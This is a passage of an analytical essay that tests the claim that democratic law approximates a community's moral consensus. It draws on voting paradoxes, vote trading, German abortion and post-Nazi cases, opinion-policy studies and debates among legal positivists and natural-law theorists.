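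One way out is to vote on the reasons and let the conclusion follow. This sounds like the "rational consideration" that Johnston says produces shared values, but it can commit a group to a policy that none of its members wants. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these reasons and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each reason has a two-to-one majority, so if the group votes on the reasons, it must approve the sacrifice. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, notes that the ideal of deliberative democracy doesn't settle whether a group should vote on the reasons or on the conclusion.

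Requiring a large enough supermajority for each judgment also prevents contradictions, but it leaves many questions unanswered. A legislature can't leave them unanswered indefinitely, because existing law stays in force while it waits.

### Agendas, trades and vetoes

So far we have assumed that everyone votes sincerely and nobody tries to manipulate the result. Real legislatures have chairs, committees and parties that know the rules well enough to manipulate it.

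Condorcet discovered a paradox that gives the chair of a legislature a good deal of power. Suppose the members are choosing a penalty for possessing a drug. One third prefer prison to a fine and a fine to no penalty. Another third prefer a fine to no penalty and no penalty to prison. The rest prefer no penalty, but would choose prison over a fine because they think fines punish only the poor. Two-thirds then prefer prison to a fine, two-thirds prefer a fine to no penalty, and two-thirds prefer no penalty to prison.

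If the chamber votes on two options at a time and drops the loser, the order decides the outcome. A chair who wants prison can put the fine against no penalty first. The fine wins, then loses to prison. A chair who wants no penalty can start with prison against the fine. Prison wins, then loses to no penalty. Under either order, members vote honestly and the final result has a two-thirds majority, so a large majority is poor evidence that the law matches a settled view. Manipulation may be harder in more complicated cases. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* mentions a model of voting on one issue after another in which finding the right order is computationally demanding. A chair can also use the simpler tactic of refusing to schedule a vote.

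Legislators also trade votes. Suppose Ana badly wants to ban fur farming and slightly dislikes a bill to close shops on Sundays. Ben badly wants the shops closed and slightly dislikes the fur ban. Carla opposes both bills. Each bill would lose two to one, but if Ana and Ben agree to support each other's bills, both pass. The law then contains two prohibitions, each opposed by two of the three legislators. If the legislators represent their voters accurately, both are cases of over-inclusion.

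The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended vote trading in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), partly because it allows strong preferences to count for more than weak ones. Suppose Ana and Ben each want a different bill and agree to vote for both, while Carla opposes both. If each bill benefits its supporter by 5 and harms each of the other two people by 2, the trade creates a net gain of 1 per bill. If each bill harms Carla by 4 instead, there is a net loss of 1 per bill, but Ana and Ben will still make the deal. Vote trading may be good or bad policy, but either way it makes the law a worse guide to what most people think about each act.

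Vetoes work in the opposite direction, by stopping laws that most people want. A federal bill in the United States normally has to get through committees, both chambers, a Senate rule that usually requires 60 of 100 votes to end debate, and the president. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy generally becomes harder to change as more actors have to agree, especially if they want different things. The law that results then depends heavily on what the law was before. Nay concedes something like this in *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* when he calls the structure of political power that law reflects "path-dependent".

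The error that vetoes cause is at least predictable, because they bias the law toward past opinion. If many people had the power to block changes to an old rule, that rule is weaker evidence of today's opinion than one the legislature has just passed.

### A compromise on abortion

German abortion law is an example of how these pressures can shape a rule on a moral question. At reunification in 1990, the country had two abortion laws. East Germany had allowed abortion on request in the first twelve weeks since 1972. Since 1976, West Germany had treated abortion as a crime unless there was a recognized ground, such as danger to the woman's health or serious hardship. The Unification Treaty required the new parliament to agree on a common rule by the end of 1992.

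Germany's parliament voted in 1992 to make abortion lawful in the first twelve weeks if the woman had counseling. The Federal Constitutional Court, which in effect had a veto, struck that provision down in 1993. It ruled that the state had a duty to protect unborn life, so these abortions had to remain unlawful, but that parliament could rely on counseling instead of punishment. Parliament adopted this approach in 1995. An abortion without one of the special grounds is still unlawful, but it is not punished if a doctor performs it within twelve weeks of conception and the woman had counseling at least three days before. The counselor must try to encourage her to continue the pregnancy but leave the outcome open.

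Few people would have drafted this rule from their own convictions. Someone who thinks abortion kills an innocent person has no obvious reason to leave it unpunished, and someone who thinks it is a woman's right has no reason to call it unlawful. People in a consensus support a rule because they think it is right, while people in a compromise think a different rule would be right but prefer this one to losing or continuing the fight. A legislator votes yes in both cases, so the vote doesn't show whether a law is a consensus or a compromise. Compromises can become consensuses when people grow up with them, and some Germans regard the 1995 rule as a fair balance, but showing that a consensus has formed takes evidence other than the vote.

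Johnston's advice to follow the spirit of a law when it conflicts with the letter is also hard to apply to this rule, because the spirit could be either the protection of unborn life or respect for the woman's decision. *Legislation, Planning and Deliberation* raises a similar problem about statutes in general. If a statute merely serves the aims of the legislators who happened to support it, the state can only tell someone it coerces that a majority won the vote. According to the essay, that explanation probably could not justify much. Yet it may be the most accurate one available for a compromise, because the people who voted for the law shared no single purpose.

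A cross-party group of German legislators introduced a bill in November 2024 to make early abortions lawful after counseling. The bill was still in committee at the time of the February 2025 election, so parliament never held a final vote on it. The survival of the 1995 rule therefore does not prove that parliament reconsidered and reaffirmed it.

### Law that no legislature voted on

Much of the law comes from outside the legislature. In the United States, federal agencies have typically issued around three thousand final rules a year, while Congress passes a few hundred laws in a two-year term. Legislatures often state a principle that nearly everyone accepts and leave the hard part to an agency. For example, Congress has banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has to work out which practices are unfair.

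Agency rules still count as democratic law because agencies answer to elected bodies, but their link to public opinion is weak. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them. Anyone may comment, though a company with millions of dollars at stake is more likely to do so than a customer who might lose five. The agency is also supposed to consider the comments' arguments rather than count how many people are on each side. The process is therefore better suited to refining a rule than to measuring public opinion of it.

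Judges make law through precedent, because courts treat earlier decisions as binding or persuasive in later cases. A legislature can usually overturn a precedent that isn't based on the constitution. Its failure to do so is weak evidence of approval, for the same reasons that the survival of an old statute is.

Some lawyers think judges refine moral principles better than legislatures do. In the English case *Omychund v Barker* (1744), William Murray, who later became Lord Mansfield, argued that the common law "works itself pure" and is therefore superior to an act of parliament. Older authority excluded non-Christian witnesses, but the court admitted evidence that Hindus gave under an oath of their own religion, on the principle that an oath depends on belief in a god who punishes lying. The judges identified the reason for the old rule and discarded the part that it didn't support.

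This can continue over generations. In 1852 New York's highest court held a manufacturer liable for selling poison labeled as a harmless medicine, even though the woman who took it had bought it from someone else. Later decisions applied the idea to a badly built scaffold and an exploding coffee urn. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo applied it to a car with a defective wheel. He concluded from the earlier cases that manufacturers owe a general duty of care to people whom a carelessly made product would foreseeably endanger. No legislator had to anticipate all these products. Each court started from an actual injury, heard both sides and explained its decision in writing, so that later courts could extend the reasoning or correct it.

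*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), which applies legal theory to AI alignment, argues that as interpretations of a rule accumulate, they clarify its core meaning and how to think about cases at its edges. Deciding concrete cases also lets people with different values agree on an outcome without agreeing on the underlying principle, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. This gives courts an advantage over a legislature that is trying to draft a general principle everyone can support.

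But courts hear only the disputes that someone can afford to bring, and the order in which cases arrive can affect doctrine much as a chair's agenda affects a bill. Judges also disagree, and as Waldron points out, they settle their disagreements by voting. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit describes three judges who must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. A majority therefore favors a retrial, although a majority rejects each of the grounds for one. A later court following this precedent will know the result but have no majority view of the reason for it.

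Even when courts refine a principle, they have no reliable way to check the result against public opinion. By 1916 most New Yorkers may well have agreed that a carmaker should be held responsible for a defective wheel, but the procedure did not require Cardozo to find out.

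## How closely enacted law matches public opinion and moral judgment

No step in lawmaking guarantees that a statute will match public opinion, but statutes may still match it often. Political scientists have measured how often they do, mostly with American polls about policy. Legal scholars and psychologists have also compared criminal codes with what ordinary people think offenders deserve, which comes closer to comparing law with ethics.

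### Responsiveness without congruence

The polling research uses two measures. Congruence is whether the law on an issue matches what the majority wants on that issue. Responsiveness is how far law changes when public opinion changes. Researchers often estimate responsiveness by comparing places at one time, with the equation

Policy = α + β × Opinion + e,

where β is the responsiveness, α is a constant and e covers everything else that affects policy. If lawmakers ignore the public, β is zero.

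A set of states can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose support for a law is 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75 percent in five states, and only the last two have passed it. As a group, the states are responsive, since the law exists where support is highest. But a majority wants the law in all five, so only 40 percent are congruent. If all five had passed it, congruence would be perfect and β would be zero, because policy wouldn't vary with opinion. Matsusaka (2024) points out that the two measures have no logical connection, and that researchers who compare β between states or parties may therefore misjudge which ones represent people better.

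Johnston's argument depends more on congruence than on responsiveness. Someone who checks an act's legality to learn what the community thinks of it gets little help from knowing that the law would probably be stricter if the community disapproved more.

The best-known American study, *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012), estimated public support in each state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. National surveys contain too few people from small states to measure opinion there directly, so Lax and Phillips estimated how support varied with traits such as age, race and education, then weighted the results by each state's demographic makeup. They found that policy was highly responsive to opinion on the specific issue, even after they controlled for other influences, but that it matched what the majority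 wanted only half the time.

State policy matched majority opinion about half the time, the same rate that random choices on yes-or-no questions would produce. But Lax and Phillips found that policy did respond to public opinion, so the states were not choosing at random. They attribute the mismatch partly to states overreacting to ideology and party, which makes policy more polarized than residents are. Liberal states tend to go further left than their residents want, and conservative states further right.

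Other studies of the states give similar figures. Matsusaka, in *Institutions and Popular Control of Public Policy*, compared law with majority opinion on 10 high-profile issues in all 50 states and found that they matched 59 percent of the time. The match rate was 17 to 19 percent higher in states that allow initiatives, in which citizens propose laws and vote on them directly. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* confirms with newer data that state law often departs from majority opinion, but reports some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration policies. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was large. This is encouraging for Johnston, because consensus ethics concerns large majorities rather than bare ones.

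All these figures probably understate how well the law as a whole fits opinion. Pollsters seldom ask about undisputed rules, such as the ban on robbery, so the studies leave most of them out. If 70 of a state's 100 rules were undisputed and all matched opinion, and half of the other 30 matched too, overall congruence would be 85 percent. But people have the least need to consult the law to learn what the majority thinks when a rule is undisputed. On contested questions, where they might want to consult it, the state studies suggest that the law is only slightly better than a guess.

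Polls can also mislead about what people want from a particular law, because the question may describe it badly. A newer study avoids this problem by using referendums. In some states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on a law that the legislature has passed. The data cover 32 such laws in nine states and 4,094 votes by individual legislators, according to a draft of the study (Matsusaka 2024). In the published version, legislators voted with the majority in their own districts 66 percent of the time (Matsusaka 2025). Referendum voters may differ from the rest of the public, and laws that provoke a petition are unusually controversial, so the figure may not hold for ordinary legislation.

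A legislature can also match public opinion less often than its individual members do. *Issue representation*, an unsigned summary of research on the US Congress, says representatives vote with their district's majority on most major issues, but Congress failed to represent the national majority in roughly half of the policy areas it addressed from 2006 to 2022. Vetoes are one likely reason for this difference.

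### Whose opinion counts

The evidence most often cited against views like Johnston's, that no minority can game the law, is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans about proposed changes in national policy, and recorded whether each change happened within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution ("average citizens") and at the 90th percentile ("economic elites"), and scored organized interest groups' support or opposition.

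The coefficients below show how strongly each predictor was associated with policy change. The last column shows the association when the other two predictors are held constant.

| | Alone | With the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In Gilens and Page's study, the preferences of average citizens seem to influence American policy a good deal when considered alone. Their coefficient falls almost to zero once the model also includes economic elites and interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, which journalists took to mean that America was an oligarchy.

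The main criticism is that the two income groups' preferences are too similar for the method to separate their influence. Their levels of support for policies had a correlation of 0.94, which fell to 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir (2015) tested the method on artificial data with the same correlation, giving average citizens a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the elites. In more than 20 percent of trials, a similar regression estimated average citizens' coefficient at essentially zero.

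Bashir also found that the groups were on opposite sides of only 185 questions, and that average citizens got their way on 47 percent of those. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien noted in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that the middle and the rich agreed on about 90 percent of the questions, so there were few disagreements for the rich to win.

Average citizens won 47 percent of disagreements, but this doesn't prove they have influence, because a coin toss would give them about half. Gilens also found that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favored. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns (2015) answered that this finding came from 5.1 percent of the data. He calculated that only 20 policies in more than two decades would have turned out differently if middle-income people had done as well as the affluent on those proposals.

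Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, objected to treating such agreement as representation. His objection is a good one if the question is who rules, but the equivalence claim is about the content of law, and a law that middle-income people get only because richer people want it still matches middle-income opinion. Coincidence does undermine Johnston's explanation of the match, which credits democratic procedure. If lawmakers listen only to the affluent, the match will last only as long as the two groups agree.

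In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens tried to separate the groups by looking only at policies where one group's support exceeded another's by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that this restriction produces Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. Four invented policies show how this can happen.

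| | Affluent support | Low-income support | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A (affluent prefer it more) | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Policy B (affluent prefer it more) | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| Policy C (poor prefer it more) | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Policy D (poor prefer it more) | 50% | 70% | 30% |

From A to B and from C to D, low-income support rises by 20 points and the chance of adoption rises by 10 points. But when all four policies are pooled, the average chance of adoption is 30 percent whether low-income support is 30, 50 or 70 percent, so the poor appear to have no influence. The pooled chance still rises with support among the affluent.

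The invented figures are equally consistent with a government that listens only to the affluent and with one that gives both groups the same weight but finds the policies that the poor prefer 10 points harder to pass, perhaps because they cost more. Enns concludes that Gilens's data can't be used to determine which income group has more influence. But he finds that policy change reflects the preferences of the public as a whole, even when he accounts for the positions of business and mass-based interest groups.

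None of this supports Johnston's assertion about powerful minorities. Enns notes that a family at the 90th percentile earned a little over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers might earn in Bakersfield, California, so such families are hardly the minority people worry about. Enns thinks the superrich probably have undue influence, though these data can't measure it, and Bashir warns readers not to conclude that the wealthiest Americans and business interests have no advantage. The critics have weakened the case that average citizens have no influence, but they don't claim that nobody can game the law.

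The dataset's figures on large majorities may be its most useful for consensus ethics. About a third of all the proposed changes happened. According to Bashir, a change happened 47 percent of the time when at least 80 percent of middle-income people wanted it, and 52 percent of the time when at least 80 percent of the affluent did. Very broad support therefore raised the chance of change considerably, but more than half the time a middle-income majority of that size still didn't get the change within four years.

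### European evidence

Research in Europe has found similar results. *The Opinion-Policy Nexus in Europe and the Role of Political Institutions* (Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov, 2019) compared public opinion with law on 20 specific policies in 31 countries. A policy was more likely to be in force where more people supported it. This is evidence of responsiveness, but law can be responsive and still often be incongruent with opinion, as in the five invented states.

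Switzerland allows a closer comparison, because its citizens vote in national referendums on many questions that parliament has already decided. *Voting Against Your Constituents?* (Giger and Klüver, 2016) compares the votes of members of parliament with those of their constituents. Members with more ties to sectional groups, such as business associations, were more likely to depart from their voters' wishes, while those with more ties to groups that promote a public cause were less likely to. This is some evidence against Johnston's assertion, but it doesn't prove that the ties changed anyone's vote, because business groups may recruit members who already agree with them.

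Researchers disagree about the influence of income in Europe too. Wouter Schakel, studying the Netherlands, and Ruben Mathisen, studying Norway, both found that policy followed the preferences of the well-off much more closely than everyone else's. Both countries, unlike the United States, use proportional representation, so if Schakel and Mathisen are right, that system doesn't prevent the gap. Enns says their work shares the flaw he finds in Gilens's. Elkjær and Iversen, by contrast, concluded in 2020 that middle classes in rich democracies largely get the redistribution they want.

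### Why a policy preference is not yet a moral judgment

These studies mostly record what people want the government to do, which can differ from what they think is right or wrong. Gilens's data include at least nine questions about NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. A factory worker may have opposed it because he feared for his job, without thinking that signing it was immoral.

People who share a moral judgment may also want different laws because they disagree about the facts. Two voters may both think the state should protect drug users from harm, but one believes prohibition saves lives and the other believes it drives users toward contaminated drugs. A poll on prohibition would record a disagreement despite their shared moral judgment. And people who condemn an act, such as an extramarital affair, may not want a law against it.

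The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues distinguish some of these cases by asking people both where they stand on an issue and how far that position reflects their core moral beliefs. The political scientist Timothy Ryan used this approach in *Reconsidering Moral Issues in Politics* (2014) and found that some people see economic questions such as Social Security as moral ones, and that some people don't see the standard "moral issues" that way. A researcher therefore can't measure consensus ethics just by keeping the poll questions about abortion and discarding those about trade.

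So congruence with policy preferences is weak evidence for or against the equivalence claim. A state could enact every policy the majority wants and still permit many things the majority considers wrong. It could also reject a popular subsidy without offending anyone's moral judgment.

### Criminal codes and deserved punishment

Criminal law is a better test of how closely law matches moral judgment, because judgments about who deserves punishment are moral judgments. In *Justice, Liability, and Blame* (1995), Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley reported 18 studies in which laypeople read short scenarios and assigned punishments, from no liability to death. Robinson and Darley varied the details that matter to lawyers and compared the answers with legal rules, chiefly those of the Model Penal Code. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published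 the code in 1962, and many state legislatures have drawn on it.

One of the largest mismatches concerned attempts. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who intends a crime is guilty of an attempt once he has taken a "substantial step" toward it, and the code generally grades the attempt as seriously as the completed crime. The participants thought that someone at an early stage, such as a man who plans to break into a safe but has only inspected the shop and collected his tools, deserved little or no punishment. Even when an offender had done everything he could and failed, they gave him less punishment than they would have given for the completed crime.

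The law and participants' judgments also differed on deaths during other crimes. Most American states have a felony murder rule, under which an accidental killing during a robbery can count as murder. Participants treated such deaths more like manslaughter, and they were even more lenient toward an accomplice who hadn't caused the death. The Model Penal Code had moved away from the traditional rule, so the experts who drafted it were closer to lay opinion on this point than many elected legislatures were.

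The law was more lenient than the participants toward people who fail to help. In most American states, someone who sees a stranger drowning and could easily throw a rope commits no crime by walking away. Many participants would have punished him, though lightly. The law is therefore too harsh in some cases and too lenient in others, by the participants' standards, which makes its errors harder to correct for.

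Participants did agree with the codes in punishing deliberate harm more than reckless harm, and reckless harm more than carelessness. Both also excused people who used necessary force in self-defense or whose severe mental illness had left them unable to control or understand what they did. Lawyers and laypeople have similar views on the structure of criminal law and the ranking of clear cases of violence and theft, but they differ over where to draw the law's boundaries and how much weight to give each factor.

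The samples were small and fairly local, and an average sentence can hide wide disagreement, as Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein later showed. The code can therefore differ from the average answer without differing from a consensus. Using the Model Penal Code also makes the results harder to apply to democratic law. Where a state legislature departed from the model, a comparison with the model reflects the drafters' choices rather than the legislature's.

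A later study suggests why the equivalence claim seems more obvious than this evidence warrants. In *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law*, Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2001) questioned residents of four states, each of which had an unusual rule, such as a duty to help a person in danger. Residents were generally no better at identifying their own state's unusual rule than anyone else. People seemed to guess what the law was from what they thought it ought to be, which would make law and morality appear to agree whatever the statute contained.

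### What a direct test would measure

A direct test of the equivalence claim would fill in the earlier table of ten kinds of act with real acts and opinions. Researchers would need a fair sample of acts. A sample drawn only from the statute book could include prohibitions that the community doesn't share, but it would miss every act that the community condemns and the law ignores. Researchers would therefore also have to ask people, without prompting, what they consider seriously wrong, and add those acts to the sample.

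A representative sample of the public would then say whether each act is wrong and, separately, whether the law should forbid it. The first answer measures moral judgment, which is the subject of Johnston's thesis, and the second measures a policy preference. Collecting both would show how many mismatches between law and moral judgment exist because lawmakers missed the consensus, and how many exist because people don't want the law to forbid some acts they consider wrong.

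Before seeing the results, the researchers would have to decide how much agreement counts as consensus, how to treat disputed acts and how to weight acts by how serious they are, since these choices can change the score in such a table. They would also have to decide whether a law that the police never enforce counts as a prohibition.

Dictatorships also forbid murder and theft, so a match between law and public morality in a democracy does not show that democracy produced it. Researchers would also have to show that democratic law fits its public's morality better than undemocratic law fits the morality of the people under it, preferably on matters where publics disagree with one another.

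Nobody appears to have tested how closely a whole body of law matches public moral judgment. Robinson and Darley came closest, but they chose doctrines that raised interesting disputes in legal theory, so the mismatches they found don't give an error rate for the whole criminal code. Family, contract and tax law would need separate studies, and researchers might find few people with moral judgments about much of the tax code.

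## Legal positivism and its critics on whether law is moral by nature

Counting how often law matches moral judgment makes sense only if one can identify law and morality independently. Legal positivists believe this is possible, but natural law theorists believe that law is at least partly moral by nature. If the natural law theorists are right, some of the connection Johnston asserts would hold whatever the polls found.

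### How officials recognize law

The early positivists Jeremy Bentham and John Austin thought laws were a sovereign's commands, backed by threats. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that many laws aren't commands. The rules on how to get married, for example, don't require anyone to marry. The theory also can't explain what gives a sovereign the right to make law, as opposed to the power to threaten people.

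Hart thought law in every legal system rested on a custom among officials, which he called the rule of recognition. This rule specifies what counts as law in that system. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it exists only because officials practice it, and they appeal to it when they argue about which standards bind them.

Suppose a customer lights a cigarette in an English pub and an enforcement officer gives him a £50 penalty notice. The amount comes from regulations that the government made in 2007 under powers granted by the Health Act 2006, which also created the offense. The Act is law because both houses of Parliament passed it and the Queen assented to it. Their approval creates law because English judges and officials treat it as doing so, and the explanation ends with that practice. None of these steps requires asking whether smoking in a pub is wrong or whether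 most people support the ban.

Moral arguments did help produce the ban. Members of Parliament had a free vote on whether to include pubs, and many of them thought bar staff shouldn't have to breathe other people's smoke. These arguments explain why Parliament passed the Act, but they don't make it law. If everyone in England decided tomorrow that smoking in pubs was fine, officers could go on issuing penalties until Parliament repealed the ban.

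The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Canada to show that a law's validity doesn't always come from an earlier law. The United Kingdom's Parliament enacted Canada's 1982 constitution, so Canadian law can be traced back through a chain of earlier laws to British law. Yet if the British Parliament repealed the Act that contains it today, Canada's constitution would stay in force, because Canadian officials no longer treat British statutes as a source of their law.

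According to Hart, a legal system exists if people generally obey its rules and officials accept its rule of recognition. Ordinary people need only comply passively, and Hart warned that law could therefore become remote from the life of a society. His theory requires consensus only among officials and only about where law comes from, so a statute could be valid even if every ordinary citizen thought it immoral.

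### What positivists deny and what they allow

Hart's separation thesis is that law and morality have no necessary connection. In *The Concept of Law* he wrote that laws need not satisfy the demands of morality, "though in fact they have often done so". He also wrote that the law of every modern state shows the influence of accepted morality "at a thousand points", through both legislation and the gradual work of judges.

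Hart thought some overlap between law and morality was close to inevitable. People are vulnerable to one another, roughly equal in strength, only somewhat generous, and short of things they need, so any group that wants to survive will need rules against violence and some rules about property and promises. But Hart also points out, in a passage quoted in *The Folk Concept of Law* (Flanagan and Hannikainen, 2020), that law need not extend these minimum protections to everyone it governs, and often hasn't. A slave state, for example, can forbid murder among the free without protecting slaves.

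The separation thesis defeats the claim that democratic law and consensus ethics are identical, at least if "identical" describes what law is, but it does not affect the claim that law approximates consensus ethics. A weather forecast that turns out to be wrong is still a forecast, so forecasts are not accurate by nature, but they can still be useful. Finding out how accurate they are requires comparing them with the weather. Similarly, finding out how closely law approximates consensus ethics requires comparing statutes with public morality.

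Johnston might do better to side with the positivists. If a rule had to match the community's morality to count as law, the law would match that morality by definition, but people would have to know the morality before they could tell what the law was. That would rule out Johnston's intended use of the law, which is to find out what the community's morality is.

The slogan "no necessary connection" goes a little too far. The positivist Joseph Raz held that law necessarily claims moral authority, since officials everywhere speak of duties and rights and present their rules as binding, not merely dangerous to ignore. Bix (2023) examines this claim critically, but if it is true, it connects law to morality in every legal system, even a tyranny, where officials also talk about duty. A claim to moral authority can be false, so the connection is no evidence that a legal system's rules are good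 or that the public agrees with them.

Positivists also think that showing a rule is law does not settle whether people should obey it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hart thought fairness could create some duty to obey the law, though not unfair or pointless laws, and Raz thought there was no general duty to obey even in a just state.

### When a legal system adopts a moral test

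Some constitutions use moral terms. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", and it is hard to decide whether a punishment is cruel without making a moral judgment. Positivists disagree about how to describe such clauses.

Inclusive positivists think that a legal system can make morality a condition of legal validity if its officials accept that condition. Hart took this view, writing in 1979 that courts in some systems treat conformity to moral principles, such as a catalogue of individual rights, as part of their basic test of what counts as law. In such a system, a statute imposing a cruel punishment could be invalid even before a court recognized that it was.

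Exclusive positivists such as Raz think that what the law is can never depend on a moral argument. They read the Eighth Amendment as instructing judges to reason morally and then decide. On this view, a judge who asks whether a punishment is cruel uses morality that wasn't already part of the law, just as a judge can apply a foreign country's law without its being part of domestic law. The court's decision then becomes a source of law like any other. Raz's main reason comes from his account of authority, in which people can use law to settle a disagreement only if they can identify it without reopening the disagreement.

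Morality enters the law because officials accept a legal test that includes it, and they can choose the community's morality or a better one. The US Supreme Court used both in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), which ended the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. The Court first looked for a national consensus by counting states, and found that 30 of the 50 rejected the death penalty for juveniles. Of these, 12 had no death penalty and 18 exempted juveniles from it. The Court then applied its own moral judgment and concluded that juveniles are less blameworthy than adults.

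Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that states without the death penalty had expressed no view about juveniles. Without those states, the count was 18 out of 38, or 47 percent. As with the ten kinds of act, whether there was a consensus depended on which cases one counted.

The Court also assumed much of what Johnston wants to show, because it treated state legislation as the best objective evidence of the country's moral standards. A judge who measures moral consensus by counting statutes will find that statutes and consensus agree, however poorly both match what people think. The assumption is doubtful on contested questions, since Lax and Phillips found that state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time on the issues they studied.

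### Fuller's eight requirements

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that positivists had overlooked a morality built into lawmaking. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagined a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Fuller drew a requirement from each failure. Rules must be general, public, understandable, consistent with one another and possible to obey. They must apply to future rather than past conduct and not change too often, and officials must enforce them as written. Fuller argued that a ruler who fails completely at any one of these has made no legal system at all, rather than a bad one.

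Fuller's natural law theory is unusual. Donelson and Hannikainen (2020), in *Fuller and the Folk*, point out that it disqualifies rules only for failures of procedure, so Fuller can accept that a law is both unjust and fully legal. He can still explain why law deserves some respect. Public rules that apply only to future conduct give people fair notice of what they can be punished for. A ruler who punishes people under secret or retroactive rules treats them as things to control.

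Critics replied that a wicked regime could meet all eight of Fuller's requirements. Apartheid South Africa published its race laws, applied them to future conduct, and enforced them through courts. Hart thought Fuller had confused morality with effectiveness. He argued that a poisoner has to choose a dose the victim won't vomit up, but that this doesn't give poisoning an inner morality. Raz compared the requirements to the sharpness of a knife, which is useful for both slicing bread and stabbing someone.

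Fuller reasonably answered that wicked rulers have good reasons to break the rules. A ruler who has to announce in advance whom he will punish, and for what, can't easily terrorize everyone else. In the summer of 1934, Hitler had scores of his rivals and opponents killed, and his government then passed a statute declaring the killings lawful. Even the South African laws were less clear than they looked. The Population Registration Act of 1950 defined a white person partly by appearance and partly by general acceptance as white, so officials had to guess, and some people had their racial classification changed on appeal.

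A regime that meets the requirements is therefore likely to be less cruel than one that ignores them, but it can still make wicked laws. Fuller believed that coherence had more in common with goodness than with evil, though he admitted that this might seem naive.

For the equivalence claim, it matters more that Fuller's morality is a set of standards for lawmakers, not the community's moral consensus. It leaves out most of what people consider right and wrong, and it can also conflict with a consensus. If someone commits a shocking act that no statute forbade, nearly everyone may want him imprisoned, but Fuller's rule against retroactive laws counts against it.

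### Radbruch's formula and the informers

German courts faced this problem after 1945, when they had to decide how to treat people who had used Nazi law to destroy their enemies. The legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, a former minister of justice whom the Nazis had removed from his professorship, argued in 1946 that judges should normally apply even unjust statutes, because people need to be able to rely on the law, but should refuse if the injustice is intolerable. If lawmakers deliberately betrayed equality, which he considered the core of justice, he wrote that their statute "lacks completely the very nature of law", in the translation that Flanagan and Hannikainen quote.

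The best-known informer case began in 1944, when a German soldier on leave told his wife what he thought of Hitler. She reported him because she wanted to be rid of him. Nazi statutes made such remarks a crime, although the law didn't require her to report them. A military court sentenced him to death, but the authorities sent him back to the front instead, and he survived. In 1949 prosecutors charged the wife with unlawfully depriving him of his liberty, an offense under the criminal code of 1871.

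Hart discussed the case in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. According to the report he relied on, the court convicted the wife because it considered the Nazi statute too immoral to be law. Hart was glad to see her punished but thought this reasoning hid a difficult choice. Germany could let her go, or it could pass a retroactive law and openly admit that it was sacrificing one moral principle to uphold another. Pretending that the old statute had never been law would let people overlook the sacrifice.

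Fuller replied in the same journal. He also preferred a retroactive statute, because it would mark a clean break with the past, but he didn't accept that judges acting without one would be ignoring valid law. Nazi courts had twisted the wording of statutes whenever it suited the regime. One of the statutes in the soldier's case applied to public remarks, but the soldier had spoken privately to his wife. Fuller thought a system run this way had lost much of its claim to be law, regardless of whether its aims were evil.

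In 1960 the scholar H. O. Pappe showed that the report was wrong and that the German court had treated the Nazi statute as valid. It convicted the wife because she had informed on her husband voluntarily, for personal reasons, and must have known that this was "contrary to the sound conscience and sense of justice of all decent human beings". The case is therefore not an example of Radbruch's formula, but the philosophical arguments don't depend on it.

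The court's phrase about decent human beings depends on a moral standard that doesn't come from how many people agree. The phrase can look like an appeal to consensus, but the word "decent" excludes anyone who disagrees, so someone must first use that standard to decide who is decent.

Radbruch's standard doesn't depend on consensus either. A statute that deliberately betrays equality fails his test even if nine-tenths of the country supports it. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice drew on Radbruch's formula when it upheld the convictions of two East German border guards who had shot a man climbing the Berlin Wall. The judges appealed to convictions about human dignity common to all peoples, and to a human rights treaty that East Germany had ratified. This is closer to consensus, but it is the consensus of humanity at large, and the judges used it to overrule the law of a particular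 state.

The Nazis, by contrast, wrote popular morality into their criminal law. A 1935 amendment allowed judges to punish acts that no statute covered if the acts deserved punishment according to the basic idea of a criminal statute and "healthy popular feeling". Nobody polled the public, and judges and party officials were free to decide which feelings counted as healthy. An inclusive positivist could say this system made a supposed consensus part of its law. Fuller could reply that nobody can know in advance what such a rule forbids.

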